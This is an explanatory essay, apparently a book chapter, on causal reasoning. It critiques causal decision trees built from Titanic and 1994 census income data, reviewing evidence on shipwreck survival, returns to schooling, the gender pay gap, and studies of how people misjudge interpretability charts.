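The economists Frey, Savage and Torgler compared the Titanic with the Lusitania, a liner torpedoed in 1915 with a similar number and mix of people on board. Torgler told HeraldNet's *Women and children first?* that women on the Titanic had a 53 percent higher probability of surviving than men. (This must mean 53 percentage points, since the women's rate was about three and a half times the men's.) Women had no advantage on the Lusitania. The economists attributed the contrast to how long each ship took to sink. The Titanic took 160 minutes, which they considered long enough for social norms to take hold, and the Lusitania less than 20.

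The Titanic and the Lusitania differ in too many ways to show whether women survive more often when a ship sinks slowly. *Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters* (Elinder and Erixson, 2012) covers 18 disasters between 1852 and 2011, involving more than 15,000 people. Women had a clear advantage on two of the ships, the Titanic and the Birkenhead, and a clear disadvantage on eleven, with no clear difference on the other five. On the sixteen ships other than the Titanic and the Lusitania, which earlier researchers had already studied, 17.9% of women survived, compared with 34.6% of men. Elinder and Erixson found no sign that women did better on ships that sank slowly, so the explanation based on time, though plausible and consistent with the first two ships, failed on the other sixteen.

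Orders from the captain may matter more. Captains are known to have ordered "women and children first" on five of the 18 ships, including the Lusitania. When Elinder and Erixson tested all their hypotheses together, such an order improved women's survival relative to men's by 9.6 points. The evidence is weak, because only three of the 16 ships in that analysis had the order, and when they tested the order without the other hypotheses, the estimate was 1.9 points and not significant. Women also survived at a higher rate than men on only two of the five ships with the order, so an order alone evidently did not guarantee them an advantage. The ships are also not a random sample of shipwrecks. Most come from an almanac's list of notable disasters, and Elinder and Erixson added the Birkenhead because people often credit it with inspiring the phrase "women and children first".

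Being female helped people survive on the Titanic but usually did not help in other shipwrecks. The tree's first split, on sex, accurately describes one evacuation under particular officers. A reader who accepts the split because women generally get priority in shipwrecks is right about the Titanic but wrong about shipwrecks in general. The same belief would give that reader a reason to reject a correct tree for any of the eleven ships on which women survived at a lower rate than men.

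The belief also stems partly from the event that produced the data. According to Elinder and Erixson, the idea of "women and children first" became widespread only after the Titanic sank, and the disaster seems to have given people a mistaken picture of how others behave in such emergencies. When Li and colleagues checked their tree against common knowledge about lifeboats, they were therefore largely comparing the Titanic's records with public memory of the same disaster.

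## Age and schooling in the census income tree

People learn the beliefs behind the census tree from everyday life rather than from one famous event. Most adults have seen people earn more as they get older, and have heard from parents and teachers that staying in education leads to higher pay. Economists have also spent decades testing whether schooling raises earnings, so we can compare the tree with much better evidence.

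### The records and the tree

The data come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), a set of 48,842 records that Barry Becker extracted from the 1994 US census database. Becker kept only people over 16 who worked at least some hours and had an income above $100. Each record lists 14 features, such as age, education and occupation, and whether the person's annual income exceeded $50,000, as it did for about 24% of people in the set.

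Li and colleagues turned these features into thirteen yes-or-no columns. Age became "under 30" and "over 60", and fourteen kinds of occupation became "professional" or not. They dropped marital status, the person's role in the household, and capital gains and losses. Marital status is closely linked to both age and income, so leaving it out could matter a good deal to a method that relies on comparing similar people. They said they recoded the data to make the causes of high and low income easier to understand, and they then judged the tree partly by how easy it was to understand.

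The finished tree first splits people by whether they are under 30. It then splits those aged 30 or over by schooling, the highly educated among them by gender, and the men in that group by whether they have a professional occupation. It predicts an income above $50,000 only for those who do. Li and colleagues write that the split on age "follows common knowledge" and that the one on schooling "makes good sense too".

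However, they seem to have misread the schooling column, "education-num". They take the split at 12 to separate people with less than 12 years of education from the rest, but the column holds a code for the highest level a person reached, from 1 for preschool to 16 for a doctorate. High-school graduates have a 9, and 13 means a bachelor's degree. The split therefore separates the 12,110 people with a bachelor's degree or more from everybody else, including people who finished high school and spent a few years at college. Their explanation sounded right, but it was for a split by years of education, which the tree does not make.

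### Two orders for the same two questions

An ordinary tree grown from the same recoded data splits on schooling first and age second. Both trees group graduates aged 30 or over together. The order hardly matters if the splits only sort people, but if the root is taken to be the most important cause of income, the two trees imply different main causes.

Li and colleagues prefer their own order, again appealing to common knowledge. They argue that age should have a stronger influence than education because young adults usually earn less, "simply because of their lack of working experience". Someone who preferred the ordinary tree could argue just as easily that a degree opens up well-paid careers, and that age matters afterwards because graduates need time to advance. The causal tree itself predicts a low income for people over 30 without a degree, so getting older is evidently not enough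 to earn a high income. Most people believe both explanations, and common knowledge gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

They also report that 13.3% of the strata violated the relation between schooling and income, and only 7.75% violated the relation between age and income. They say this is why their algorithm chose age. But the algorithm chooses the column with the largest Mantel-Haenszel statistic, which they do not report for either column. Unlike that statistic, a count of strata gives a stratum of three people the same weight as a stratum of three thousand, and it ignores the size of the difference. A factor that raised the chance of a high income by one percentage point in every stratum would have no violations, while one that raised it by 40 points in nine strata out of ten, and lowered it slightly in the tenth, would have 10%.

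The ranking also depends on choices made before the algorithm ran. Age might not have come first with a cut at 25 or 40, or with a schooling column that separated people who finished high school from those who did not. The columns used for stratification almost certainly include professional occupation, a likely mediator between schooling and income, so the test removes some of schooling's effect. It also removes some of age's effect, since promotion takes time, but there is no reason to expect the two reductions to be equal.

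### What "under 30" stands for

Young workers do earn less on average, but at least four different things could produce that gap.

One is experience, which is the explanation that Li and colleagues give. The file has no column for it. If experience is what employers pay for, then "under 30" is a proxy for a short career, and a 40-year-old starting a first job should earn about as little as a 22-year-old doing the same. Economists often have to use a proxy as well. Patrinos and Psacharopoulos (2025), in *Causal Returns to Education*, describe the standard earnings equation, in which

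potential experience = age − years of schooling − 6.

This links the tree's first two questions. At 28, someone who left school after 12 years has 10 years of potential experience, and someone with 16 years of schooling has 6. If each year of schooling adds 10% to earnings and each year of early experience adds 4%, then four more years of schooling add 40%, ignoring compounding. But comparing these two people at 28 would show a difference of only 24%, because the one with more schooling has four fewer years of experience. Comparing people of the same age therefore understates the eventual return to schooling, especially among the young.

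Some people under 30 also have not finished their education. The file includes students with part-time jobs, whose incomes are low for a reason that will disappear in a year or two. In *Does Compulsory School Attendance Affect Schooling and Earnings?*, Angrist and Krueger (1991) found that average schooling in the 1980 census fell among men born in the late 1950s, partly because the youngest had not yet finished theirs.

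The link between age and income could also reflect birth cohort. Because the file covers a single year, everyone under 30 was born after about 1964, and age cannot be separated from year of birth. In Angrist and Krueger's data, average schooling rose from 12.8 years for men born in the 1930s to 13.6 for men born in the 1940s. A generation that started work in a bad labour market might also earn less for reasons unrelated to being young. Following the same people over time helps to separate the effects of age and cohort.

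Finally, the file contains only people in work. Suppose 25 of 100 people aged about 60 would earn more than $50,000 if all 100 worked. If 40 of the other 75 have retired or become too ill to work, the file contains 60 people, and the share with high incomes rises from 25% to 42% without any change in pay. This selection could make the income gap between younger and older workers too large or too small, depending on who stays out of work at each age.

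These explanations imply different remedies. An apprenticeship scheme would give young people experience, grants would help students finish sooner, and a rule against asking applicants their age would reduce discrimination. None of these remedies changes anyone's age. Waiting ten years would, but it would also change almost everything else. Holland's requirement that each person could have been in either condition is hard to meet here, because nobody has specified how a 25-year-old could have been 35 on the same day in 1994. The claim "being under 30 lowers income" is incomplete rather than false until someone specifies what would be different.

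### How a missing variable distorts the effect of schooling

Schooling is easier to treat as a cause, because people can get more of it or less. The obvious worry is that those who stay in education would have earned more anyway. Economists call the resulting error omitted-variable bias, and its size follows from a short derivation. Suppose that earnings, in percentage terms, depend on years of schooling S and ability A:

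earnings = α + βS + γA + noise,

where the noise is unrelated to schooling and ability. β is the causal effect of a year of schooling and γ is the effect of ability. Ability also varies with schooling, and a straight line through that relation gives

A = π + δS + remainder,

where δ is the average difference in ability between people one year of schooling apart, and the remainder is uncorrelated with S. An analyst who has no measure of ability is in effect putting the second equation into the first:

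earnings = (α + γπ) + (β + γδ)S + everything else.

Suppose that a year of schooling raises earnings by 7% (β), that one standard deviation of ability raises them by 10% (γ), and that people with an extra year of schooling are 0.2 standard deviations more able (δ). An analyst who leaves out ability estimates β + γδ, or 7% + 10% × 0.2 = 9%, instead of β. The bias is γδ, or 2 percentage points.

Family background can bias the estimate in either direction. Well-connected parents may help their children both to stay in education and to find good jobs, which again makes γδ positive. But suppose that a job in a family firm raises earnings by 20% and leads some people to leave school early, so that each extra year of schooling is associated with a 5-point fall in the share of people who have such a job. The bias is then 20 × (−0.05) = −1 point, and the estimate is 6%. The census file records neither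 ability nor family background, and its data don't show whether γδ is positive or negative.

*Failure of Machine Learning to infer causal effects*, a tutorial from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, simulates the hourly wages of 10,000 workers, so the true effects are known. A college degree adds 2.0 to the hourly wage. One unit of ability adds 5.0, but ability has a standard deviation of only 0.15. Workers with more ability or better-paid parents are more likely to get a degree. A linear model that includes ability recovers the true effects and explains 97.5% of the variation in wages for workers not in its training data.

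Without the ability column, the model still explains 96.8%, but it overstates the effect of a degree. The tutorial shows the error only in a chart, but its settings imply that graduates are on average about 0.195 units more able than non-graduates. The bias is therefore roughly 5.0 × 0.195 = 0.97, and a degree appears to add about 3.0 instead of 2.0. This error of nearly 50% is almost undetectable from the model's accuracy. Checking whether the estimate is plausible doesn't help either, because few people could say whether 2.0 or 3.0 is more sensible. If a degree truly had no effect, the model without ability would still estimate its effect at about 0.97, and a tree grown from those workers could well split on whether they had one.

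### Studies that isolate the effect of schooling

Stronger studies look for differences in schooling that are unrelated to ability or family. Angrist and Krueger used differences that arise from birthdays. American school districts usually admitted children who would turn six by 1 January, so boys born early in the year started school at about 6.45 years old and boys born late in the year at about 6.07. The law let them leave school at a set birthday, typically their sixteenth. A boy born in January therefore reached the leaving age with less schooling than a boy born in December, and some boys left as soon as they could.

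A variable used in this way is called an instrument. It has to change schooling, and it must not be linked to earnings by any other route. The estimate is then a ratio. In the 1970 census, men in their forties born in the first quarter of the year had 0.126 fewer years of schooling than other men and earned 0.90% less per week, so

effect of one year = 0.90% / 0.126 = 7.2%.

An ordinary regression of earnings on schooling gave 8.0%. For men of the same age in the 1980 census, the ratio gave 10.2% and the regression 7.1%. Angrist and Krueger concluded that ability causes little bias in ordinary estimates. They also checked college graduates, whom the school-leaving age does not constrain, and found no link between season of birth and earnings. They concentrated on men in their forties because earnings hardly change with age at that point. Among men in their thirties, those born early in the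 year would have earned slightly more because they were a few months older.

These estimates are uncertain. Even with 247,199 men, the 95% interval around the 7.2% runs from about 3% to 11%. The difference in schooling is also so small that a slight flaw in the instrument would change the estimate substantially. If men born in the first quarter earned 0.3% less for a reason unrelated to schooling, the true return would be (0.90 − 0.3) / 0.126, or about 4.8%. *On the Validity of Season of Birth as an Instrument* presents evidence of such a flaw, finding that the link between birth quarter and earnings is too strong for attendance laws to explain fully.

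Angrist and Krueger's larger models have a different weakness. They split the comparison by year and state of birth, which gives more than 150 instruments that each have very little influence on schooling. Weak instruments tend to pull an estimate towards the ordinary regression, even in very large samples, so they could have contributed to the main finding, which was agreement with the ordinary regression. *GMM with Many Weak Moment Conditions and Nuisance Parameters* (2025) reanalysed the data for one such model and estimated 6.0% with an older method and 4.8%, still well above zero, with one designed for weak instruments.

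Twin studies hold family background and genes constant by comparing identical twins with different amounts of schooling. Card (1999), in *The causal effect of education on earnings*, reviewed recent ones and concluded that ability inflates ordinary estimates of the return to schooling by about a tenth, so a reported 8% return would be a little over 7%. The method's weakness is that whatever made one twin stay in school longer may also have affected that twin's pay.

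Card's review also reports that studies using changes in school systems as instruments consistently gave estimates of schooling's effect on earnings 20% to 40% higher than ordinary regressions did. This goes against common sense, since removing the influence of ability should lower the estimate if able people get more schooling. Card suggests that such changes mostly affect disadvantaged young people, who may gain more than average from another year of school. Errors in recorded schooling, which lower ordinary estimates, could also contribute.

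Patrinos and Psacharopoulos found the same pattern in 182 estimates from 55 countries, with an average of 9.7% from instruments and 7.0% from ordinary regressions. Individual studies vary much more than those averages suggest, as some of the best-known ones in their review show:

| Where the difference in schooling came from | Ordinary estimate per year | Estimate from the design |
|---|---|---|
| Twins, United States | 7.4% | 9.8% |
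| School-building programme, Indonesia | 7.8% | 9.1% |
| Higher leaving ages, United States, United Kingdom and Canada | 7.8% | 14.2% |
| Higher leaving age, Germany | 6.1% | 0.0% |

Stephens and Yang (2014), in *Compulsory Education and the Benefits of Schooling*, also cast doubt on studies based on US state schooling laws. Those studies assume that, apart from the effects of the laws, differences between generations were the same in every state. But some states were also improving their schools faster than others. When Stephens and Yang let the differences between generations vary by region, the estimated effects on wages and other outcomes were no longer statistically significant, and many changed sign. School improvements had evidently confounded the earlier estimates, even though the studies used the laws to avoid confounding.

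### Whether belief in schooling has shaped the evidence

Clark and Nielsen (2026), in *The Returns to Education*, argue that published estimates of the return to schooling are biased by what researchers find plausible. The 79 estimates they collected, based on school-leaving ages and child-labour laws, average 8.2% per year of schooling. They suspect that economists who obtain a negative return look for a mistake or give up on the paper, while those who obtain an implausibly large one are less suspicious. Even if schooling never lowers anyone's earnings, sampling error should produce some negative estimates, and Clark and Nielsen think too few have been published. Among the studies they collected, imprecise ones also report larger effects, as one would expect if weak results tend to go unpublished. They put the true return between 0% and 3%.

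Patrinos and Psacharopoulos, responding to an earlier version, object that large negative returns are implausible. That may be true of the real effect of schooling, but it doesn't explain the shortage of negative estimates. The objection also relies on the same belief that Clark and Nielsen suspect has influenced which estimates get published.

Crawfurd (2026), in *The Returns to Education*, gives a better answer by reanalysing the same data. Clark and Nielsen reached 3% by fitting a line that gave noisy studies as much weight as precise ones. Weighting by precision, which is standard, gives 6.5%. They reached a still lower figure by assuming that many negative results were missing, but Crawfurd shows by simulation that their procedure understates the return even when the true return is positive. In a model that estimates how often weak results go unpublished, such results are about half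 as likely to be published as significant ones, and the estimated return is 5.3% (95% interval 2.9% to 7.6%). Most standard corrections give 5% to 6%. One gives 2.6%, which Crawfurd attributes to its lack of weighting.

Crawfurd has the stronger case, and 5% to 6% is a reasonable average for people whom the law kept in school. Publication bias exists but appears modest. However, about 96% of the variation between the estimates reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error, and some reforms probably did not raise earnings.

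### From a year of schooling to the tree's split

The common belief that schooling raises earnings is largely right, at least on average. The evidence for it comes from studies of birth dates, twins and changes in the law. The tree's second split, on schooling, doesn't show that schooling raises earnings, because a similar split would appear if schooling had no effect and graduates were just more able.

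Even the good evidence applies only partly to the tree's split on schooling. Studies of school-leaving-age laws estimate the value of one more year of school for teenagers who would otherwise have dropped out, not the value of a bachelor's degree. The tree also predicts only whether someone earns more than $50,000. If a degree takes four years and each year adds 6%, it raises earnings by about 26%. That would carry someone over $50,000 only if they would otherwise have earned between about $39,600 and $50,000. Someone who would have earned $20,000 would still be below the threshold, and someone who would have earned $90,000 would be above it even without the degree.

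## Gender and occupation in the census income tree

The census tree splits people by age and schooling, then divides graduates aged 30 or over by gender. Li and colleagues write that "gender affects income" in this group, with women earning less than men, and call this "an unfortunate finding but it could be true in reality".

Across all ages and levels of schooling, 30.4% of the men and 10.9% of the women in the file had incomes above $50,000 a year. The claim that gender affects income is about causes, and it could mean at least three things. It could refer to the total effect of being a woman, including any effect on her job and hours. It could mean that a woman earns less than a man in the same job with the same hours. Or it could mean that employers discriminate, by being less willing to hire or promote women than equally qualified men, or by paying them less. Someone who thinks women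 choose lower-paid work and someone who thinks employers underpay them would both find the tree's split on gender sensible, although they disagree about what causes the difference in income.

### What the gender split compares

When the algorithm reaches this group, it has already used two of its thirteen columns, and a third, for low schooling, has the same value for every graduate. The remaining columns are gender and nine others, few enough for the algorithm to stratify on every one that correlates with income. The nine include professional occupation and two columns for weekly hours, under 30 and over 50. All three almost certainly correlate with income among graduates. If they do, the algorithm compared men and women only within the same type of occupation and the same band of hours.

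In the finished tree, gender appears above occupation and hours do not appear, so a reader would naturally take the gender split to describe the whole income difference between male and female graduates. The test behind the split is closer to a comparison of men and women in the same job with the same hours.

The comparison is not very close, though, because the "professional" column covers about half the people in the file, so each side of it contains many different jobs. The hours columns are also coarse. Suppose a woman works 35 hours a week and a man works 50, both for $22 an hour. Over a full year she earns $40,040 and he earns $57,200. The algorithm treats their hours as alike, and only he crosses the $50,000 line, so they would add to a gender gap "within the same hours" despite their identical hourly pay.

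### Occupation and hours as mediators

More precise columns would make the second claim easier to test, but they would not help with the first. Gender comes before occupation and hours, and can influence both, so they are mediators. Suppose, with invented counts, that there are 1,000 male and 1,000 female graduates:

| | Men with high incomes | Women with high incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Professional jobs | 350 of 700 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
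| Other jobs | 60 of 300 (20%) | 120 of 600 (20%) |
| All | 410 of 1,000 (41%) | 320 of 1,000 (32%) |

Men are 9 percentage points more likely than women to have a high income, but within each type of job the difference is zero, so a causal decision tree with these columns would not split on gender. Zero would be the wrong estimate of gender's total effect, because the whole 9-point difference arises from who gets which job. The arithmetic is the same as in the dating app example, where zero was the right answer because age came before app use.

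The 9 points might also be entirely due to discrimination. If employers kept equally qualified women out of professional jobs, comparing people within those jobs would remove the effect of discrimination that the analyst was looking for. If women instead preferred other jobs, none of the 9 points would be due to discrimination by those employers, but the table would look the same. Hours raise the same difficulty. One woman may work part-time because she wants to, another because she can't find childcare, and a third because her employer offered her nothing else.

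Comparing people in the same job is the right way to answer some questions, such as whether a company pays its male and female engineers equally. But it is a mistake to treat the answer as the whole effect of gender on income, or as a measure of all discrimination.

### When the comparison within a job is itself wrong

Even the answer to the narrower question can be wrong if something unmeasured also affects who enters the job. Occupation is then a collider as well as a mediator. Suppose that half of the 1,000 men and half of the 1,000 women are highly skilled, and that the file has no column for skill. A profession admits 80% of the men, whatever their skill, but 60% of the highly skilled women and 20% of the other women. Within the profession, women are 10 percentage points less likely than equally skilled men to have a high income.

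| Inside the profession | Men with high incomes | Women with high incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Highly skilled | 280 of 400 (70%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| Less skilled | 120 of 400 (30%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| All | 400 of 800 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

An analyst without the skill column sees only the bottom row and finds no pay gap. Gender and skill were unrelated among the 2,000 people, but 75% of the women who got in are highly skilled, compared with 50% of the men, and this difference exactly offsets the women's lower pay at the same skill level.

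The same entry rule can also create a gap. If men and women of equal skill were paid equally, 210 of the 300 highly skilled women and 30 of the other 100 would have high incomes. That is 60% of the women, compared with 50% of the men. Women would appear to be favoured by 10 percentage points, although they are paid no better than equally skilled men and are more likely to be refused entry. If men faced the stricter entry rule, they would appear to be favoured instead.

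Adding a skill column would recover the true pay difference within the profession, but not the effect of the entry rule, which is visible only among the people who applied.

The tree's gender split could have this problem even before occupation is considered, because it covers only graduates with jobs. If women of earlier generations needed more ability or determination than men to get a degree, the female graduates in the file would differ from the male ones in ways the file doesn't record. The same would be true if mothers with low potential earnings were the most likely to stop working.

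### What studies of the pay gap adjust for

Economists usually study the gap in hourly pay, which avoids part of the problem with hours. The standard method, a decomposition, divides the gap in average log wages into two parts. With one characteristic X, such as years of experience, and allowing the starting level of pay to differ as well,

men's average − women's average = (X̄ₘ − X̄w) bₘ + [(aₘ − aw) + X̄w (bₘ − bw)].

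X̄ₘ and X̄w are the average amounts of experience among men and women, bₘ and bw are the pay gained from each extra year, and aₘ and aw are the starting levels. The first part is the pay gap predicted from the difference in experience, using men's rate of return. If men have three more years on average and each year adds 2% to men's pay, this part is about 6%. Economists call it the explained part and everything in the square brackets the unexplained part. "Explained" here means predicted by a difference in X, whatever caused that difference.

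Blau and Kahn (2017), in *The Gender Wage Gap*, applied the method to full-time American workers, using a long-running survey of families:

| Women's hourly pay as a share of men's | 1980 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 62.1% | 79.3% |
| Adjusted for education, experience, race and region | 71.1% | 82.1% |
| Also adjusted for occupation, industry and union membership | 79.4% | 91.6% |

In 2010 the unadjusted gap was about 21% and the fully adjusted gap about 8%. By then, education and experience explained little of the unadjusted gap, partly because women had overtaken men in education. Occupation alone accounted for about a third of it, and industry for a little under a fifth.

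Neither the 8% nor the 21% measures discrimination, although people who think it is rare often quote the first and people who think it is common often quote the second. The 8% leaves out any discrimination that affects which occupation or industry women work in. It also includes the effects of anything the survey did not record, which might be differences in skill, willingness to travel or how employers set pay. The skill example shows that the adjusted gap is not necessarily even a minimum or maximum estimate of discrimination. The gap could be zero when employers underpay women, or favour women when employers treat both sexes alike after hiring them.

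Blau and Kahn also found that the gender pay gap had narrowed much more slowly among the highest earners. This matters for the tree because its $50,000 threshold was a high income in 1994, and the gap at that level can differ from the gap at middle incomes.

The unadjusted gap has changed little since. According to the US Census Bureau, women who worked full-time all year had median earnings equal to 80.9% of men's in 2024. This figure is for annual earnings, so it isn't directly comparable with the hourly figures in the table.

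### Applications that differ only in the name

Researchers can isolate part of employers' behavior by sending them job applications from invented people. They choose at random whether each application carries a man's or a woman's name, then count how often employers reply. Because the names are assigned at random, hidden differences in skill cannot explain a gap in replies.

Kline, Rose and Walters report the largest experiment of this kind in the United States in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent more than 83,000 applications to jobs at 108 of the country's largest companies and found no statistically significant average difference in contact rates between male and female applicants. The experiment was large enough to detect a fairly small effect, since it found that distinctively Black names reduced the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points.

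The gender gap varied across companies, however, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, compared with 1.9 points for the racial gap. *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States*, a summary of the experiment by the research centre J-PAL, reports that some companies favoured women and others favoured men.

A standard deviation of 2.7 points around an average of zero could arise in several ways. If the gaps followed a bell curve, about a third of companies would favour one sex by more than 2.7 points. The standard deviation would be almost the same if 5% of companies favoured men by 8.5 points, 5% favoured women by 8.5 points, and the other 90% treated them identically. In either case, the average would not reveal the discrimination against both men and women. It could also fail to reveal an effect on pay, if the companies that preferred men offered the better-paid jobs.

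These results are good evidence against a large, general reluctance among big American employers to contact women, but they are weak evidence about the tree because the experiment took place about 25 years after the census survey, used entry-level jobs, and measured only the first reply. The careers of graduates over 30 depend mostly on later decisions, such as promotions and salary offers, and an employer could contact men and women equally often and still pay them differently.

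### Whether gender can be a cause at all

These experiments change a name on a page, not anyone's gender. Some statisticians think this is the only kind of change that makes sense here. Holland, who does not count gender as a cause, shared with his colleague Donald Rubin the motto "no causation without manipulation". If someone says that a woman did well in an exam because of coaching, we can ask how she would have done without it. Holland took the claim that she did well because she is a woman to mean only that women did better than men on average, since changing her gender would mean changing the person.

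The computer scientist Judea Pearl rejects this restriction. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) explains that, in his view, one variable causes another if the second would respond to a change in the first, whether or not anybody can make the change. Pearl therefore draws gender as a cause like any other, for example with one arrow to a person's choice of university department and another to the admissions decision.

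The philosopher James Woodward takes a position between the two. In *The Role of the Manipulability Theory in Clarifying Causal Claims*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that "being female causes one to be discriminated against" is unclear because it could refer to several changes. It could mean changing the applicant's sex but not her qualifications, changing what the employer believes about her sex, or removing biased practices through law and custom, which is the reading Holland favoured. Each change would probably affect her pay differently, so each corresponds to a separate causal claim.

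Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, chose the second kind of change, treating the decision-maker's perception of a person's race or sex as the cause. An experimenter can vary a perception, which answers Holland's objection, and a perception also begins at a definite time. Greiner, in *Timing Is Everything*, places the start of treatment at the moment the decision-maker first perceives the trait.

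This timing helps determine which variables an analyst may hold constant. If an employer first learns that an applicant is a woman when she applies at 35, that perception cannot have affected her degree or previous jobs. These are then possible confounders, and comparing applicants with similar careers is reasonable. Her later salary and duties could result from the perception, and holding them constant would then hide part of its effect. Occupation can therefore be a proper control in a study of one employer's decision and a mediator in a study of women's incomes.

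Studying how employers perceive applicants answers a narrower question. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, notes that one employer's perception cannot explain why applicants of different races have different qualifications. Earlier discrimination by other people might, so perceived race cannot simply replace race in a causal model. Weinberger prefers to say that experiments that change applicants' names manipulate a signal. A name matters only because employers treat it as information about the applicant, and changing it tests whether they act on that information. He argues mainly about race, but the reasoning also applies to a woman's name on an application.

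Hu and Kohler-Hausmann dispute a more basic assumption, that a model can separate gender from its supposed effects. Pearl's method requires modularity, the ability to change one causal link without changing the others. They compare separating gender from its effects to isolating the effect of being Catholic from the effects of Mass, the sacraments and belief in the resurrection. These are part of what Catholicism is, so if every Catholic gave them up, the word would no longer refer to the same thing. They argue that being a woman, as a social status, likewise consists partly of patterns such as which subjects and careers people consider suitable for women.

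Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use the example of Berkeley admissions, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it disappeared within departments. Pearl would compare applicants within departments to find the direct effect of gender. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that this comparison concerns a world in which mathematics is no longer seen as a male subject, and may reveal little about discrimination in a world where it is. They add that rejecting applicants for having attached earlobes would be foolish but not discrimination of the same kind, because earlobes have no social meaning. In their view, rejecting women is a special kind of wrong because of the social patterns that Pearl's comparison removes.

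Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) later extended the argument to perception in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*. They argue that someone who perceives a person's race usually also forms other beliefs, for example about income or a criminal record. Researchers who hold those beliefs constant have to decide whether the beliefs are separate from the perception of race or part of it, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think researchers often decide this on unstated moral grounds. Similar choices arise with gender. An employer who reads a woman's name may assume that she will take maternity leave. If every application in an experiment ruled that out, the gap in replies between men and women might shrink, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the experiment had removed a distortion or some of the discrimination.

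This objection is strong against anyone who equates discrimination with the gap that remains after adjusting for occupation and hours, but weaker against the experiments. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not claim that testing for discrimination is impossible. If replies fall when a woman's name replaces a man's on otherwise identical applications, the change of name caused the fall, whatever gender consists of. As Weinberger says, deciding what a name signals requires knowledge of society and a moral view of discrimination, but the test is still causal.

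The census file contains no job applications, names or employer decisions, so the tree's split on gender cannot estimate the effect of perceived gender, the version of the causal claim that an experimenter could test most directly.

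## What people accept as a sensible explanation

Li and colleagues found every split they discussed in their census tree reasonable, including the one on schooling, which they had apparently misread. They may have been careless, but people may also find it hard to notice a fault in an explanation that sounds right. Several research groups have since tested this, some with the same census file or the Titanic's records.

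### Faults hidden in the census data

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave eleven data scientists at a large technology company an altered copy of the Adult data, a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000, and charts explaining the model. Six of them worked with a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each variable, so a reader can look at the curve for age on its own. The other five used SHAP, a method that divides a model's prediction into contributions from each input variable. The participants then answered questions that touched on six problems:

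| Problem | Participants who noticed it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Age changed to 38 for 10% of people with high incomes | 4 |
| "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" listed as different kinds of employer | 1 |
| Two columns giving the same information about schooling | 3 |
| Weekly hours grouped arbitrarily (0–30, 30–60, 60–90, over 90) | 3 |
| A model trained on 1994 data and meant for use today | 10 |
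| Only 20 misclassified people from whom to work out how to improve the model | 8 |

The first fault imitates the common shortcut of filling in missing values with the average. In the full file, this would set the age of nearly 1,200 high earners to 38, so the model's predicted income jumps at 38 and drops again at 39. Kaur and colleagues report that the average participant found only 2.5 of the six problems, even though they counted any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more tests as noticing the problem. An experienced data scientist might suspect the last two problems before looking at any chart. The other four were faults in the data, and the eleven participants caught them 11 times out of a possible 44.

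One participant who saw the spike at 38 commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." This person gave no sign of having believed that 38-year-olds were unusually rich before seeing the chart. Another participant ran a separate test on age, found that it agreed with SHAP, and was fully satisfied. But the test and SHAP relied on the same faulty column, so comparing them could not have exposed the fault.

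Eleven people is a small sample, and they were working on somebody else's data with nothing at stake. They might have examined a model more carefully if they were responsible for it.

### Explanations with the wrong names

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw the correct charts. For the rest, the researchers rearranged the variable names so that the variables that contributed least to the predictions appeared to matter most, and vice versa. Anyone who checked the charts against what they knew about incomes had a good chance of noticing that something was wrong.

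Respondents who saw the rearranged names were less confident that the model was reasonable, whichever tool they used. But they were just as confident as the other respondents that the explanations were reasonable, they rated the model about as ready for use, and they were no more likely to mention a suspicion. Their doubts about the model were also misplaced, because each tool's model was the same for both groups, with an accuracy of about 90%, and the rearranged charts misdescribed it. The explanation was unfaithful, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, and respondents held its implausibility against the model.

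One respondent who saw rearranged names wrote that it made sense for a white, married, college-educated person with a full-time job in the private sector to have a high income. Most people would agree, which is why the explanation still seemed sensible with the names rearranged. Nearly every column in the census file has some familiar connection with income, so a reader can find a reason for whichever one appears at the top. Another respondent, who saw the correct names, thought the model was right to give widowed people a higher chance of a high income because they might have inherited money. If the model had given them a lower chance, the same person could have explained that widowed people tend to be older and may work fewer hours.

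At most 5.6% of respondents could accurately describe what the scores on any one type of chart represented, and about half did not understand them at all. Respondents with more experience of machine learning tended to have less confidence in the explanations and the model, but the correlations were weak (−0.17 for the explanations and −0.27 for the model).

One of the best objections to the spike came from a respondent with only two months' experience, who worried that people in their late thirties would soon be older and, if the spike were real, would lose most of its benefit within a few years. This respondent also used common sense, but to work out what else would have to be true if the pattern were real. Most of the others stopped once they had thought of a reason why it might be real.

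### Plausible answers that are wrong

In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) went on to test whether such tools help people understand a model. They registered their hypotheses before collecting data, then divided 119 practitioners into five groups. One group had no explanation tool and could write its own code. Two groups had fixed charts, from a generalised additive model or from SHAP, and two had interactive dashboards. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about the census data and the model, with some of the same faults included.

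Kaur and colleagues wrote some of the wrong answers to be plausible, and they use the Titanic as an example. Suppose a model predicts that a 37-year-old first-class passenger with a fare of $52.55 and a family size of three will survive. Cutting the fare to $10 would change the prediction to death, and most people would expect that because cheap tickets meant cabins on lower decks. Raising the family size to five would also change it, and people could explain that by saying the passenger had more people to get to the boats. Raising the age to 70 would not change the prediction, even though it sounds just as sensible because people expect the old to be less likely to survive. The researchers attribute the unchanged prediction to the passenger's being in first class.

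All three answers are about the model. Even the correct ones do not show that a cheaper ticket would have killed the passenger.

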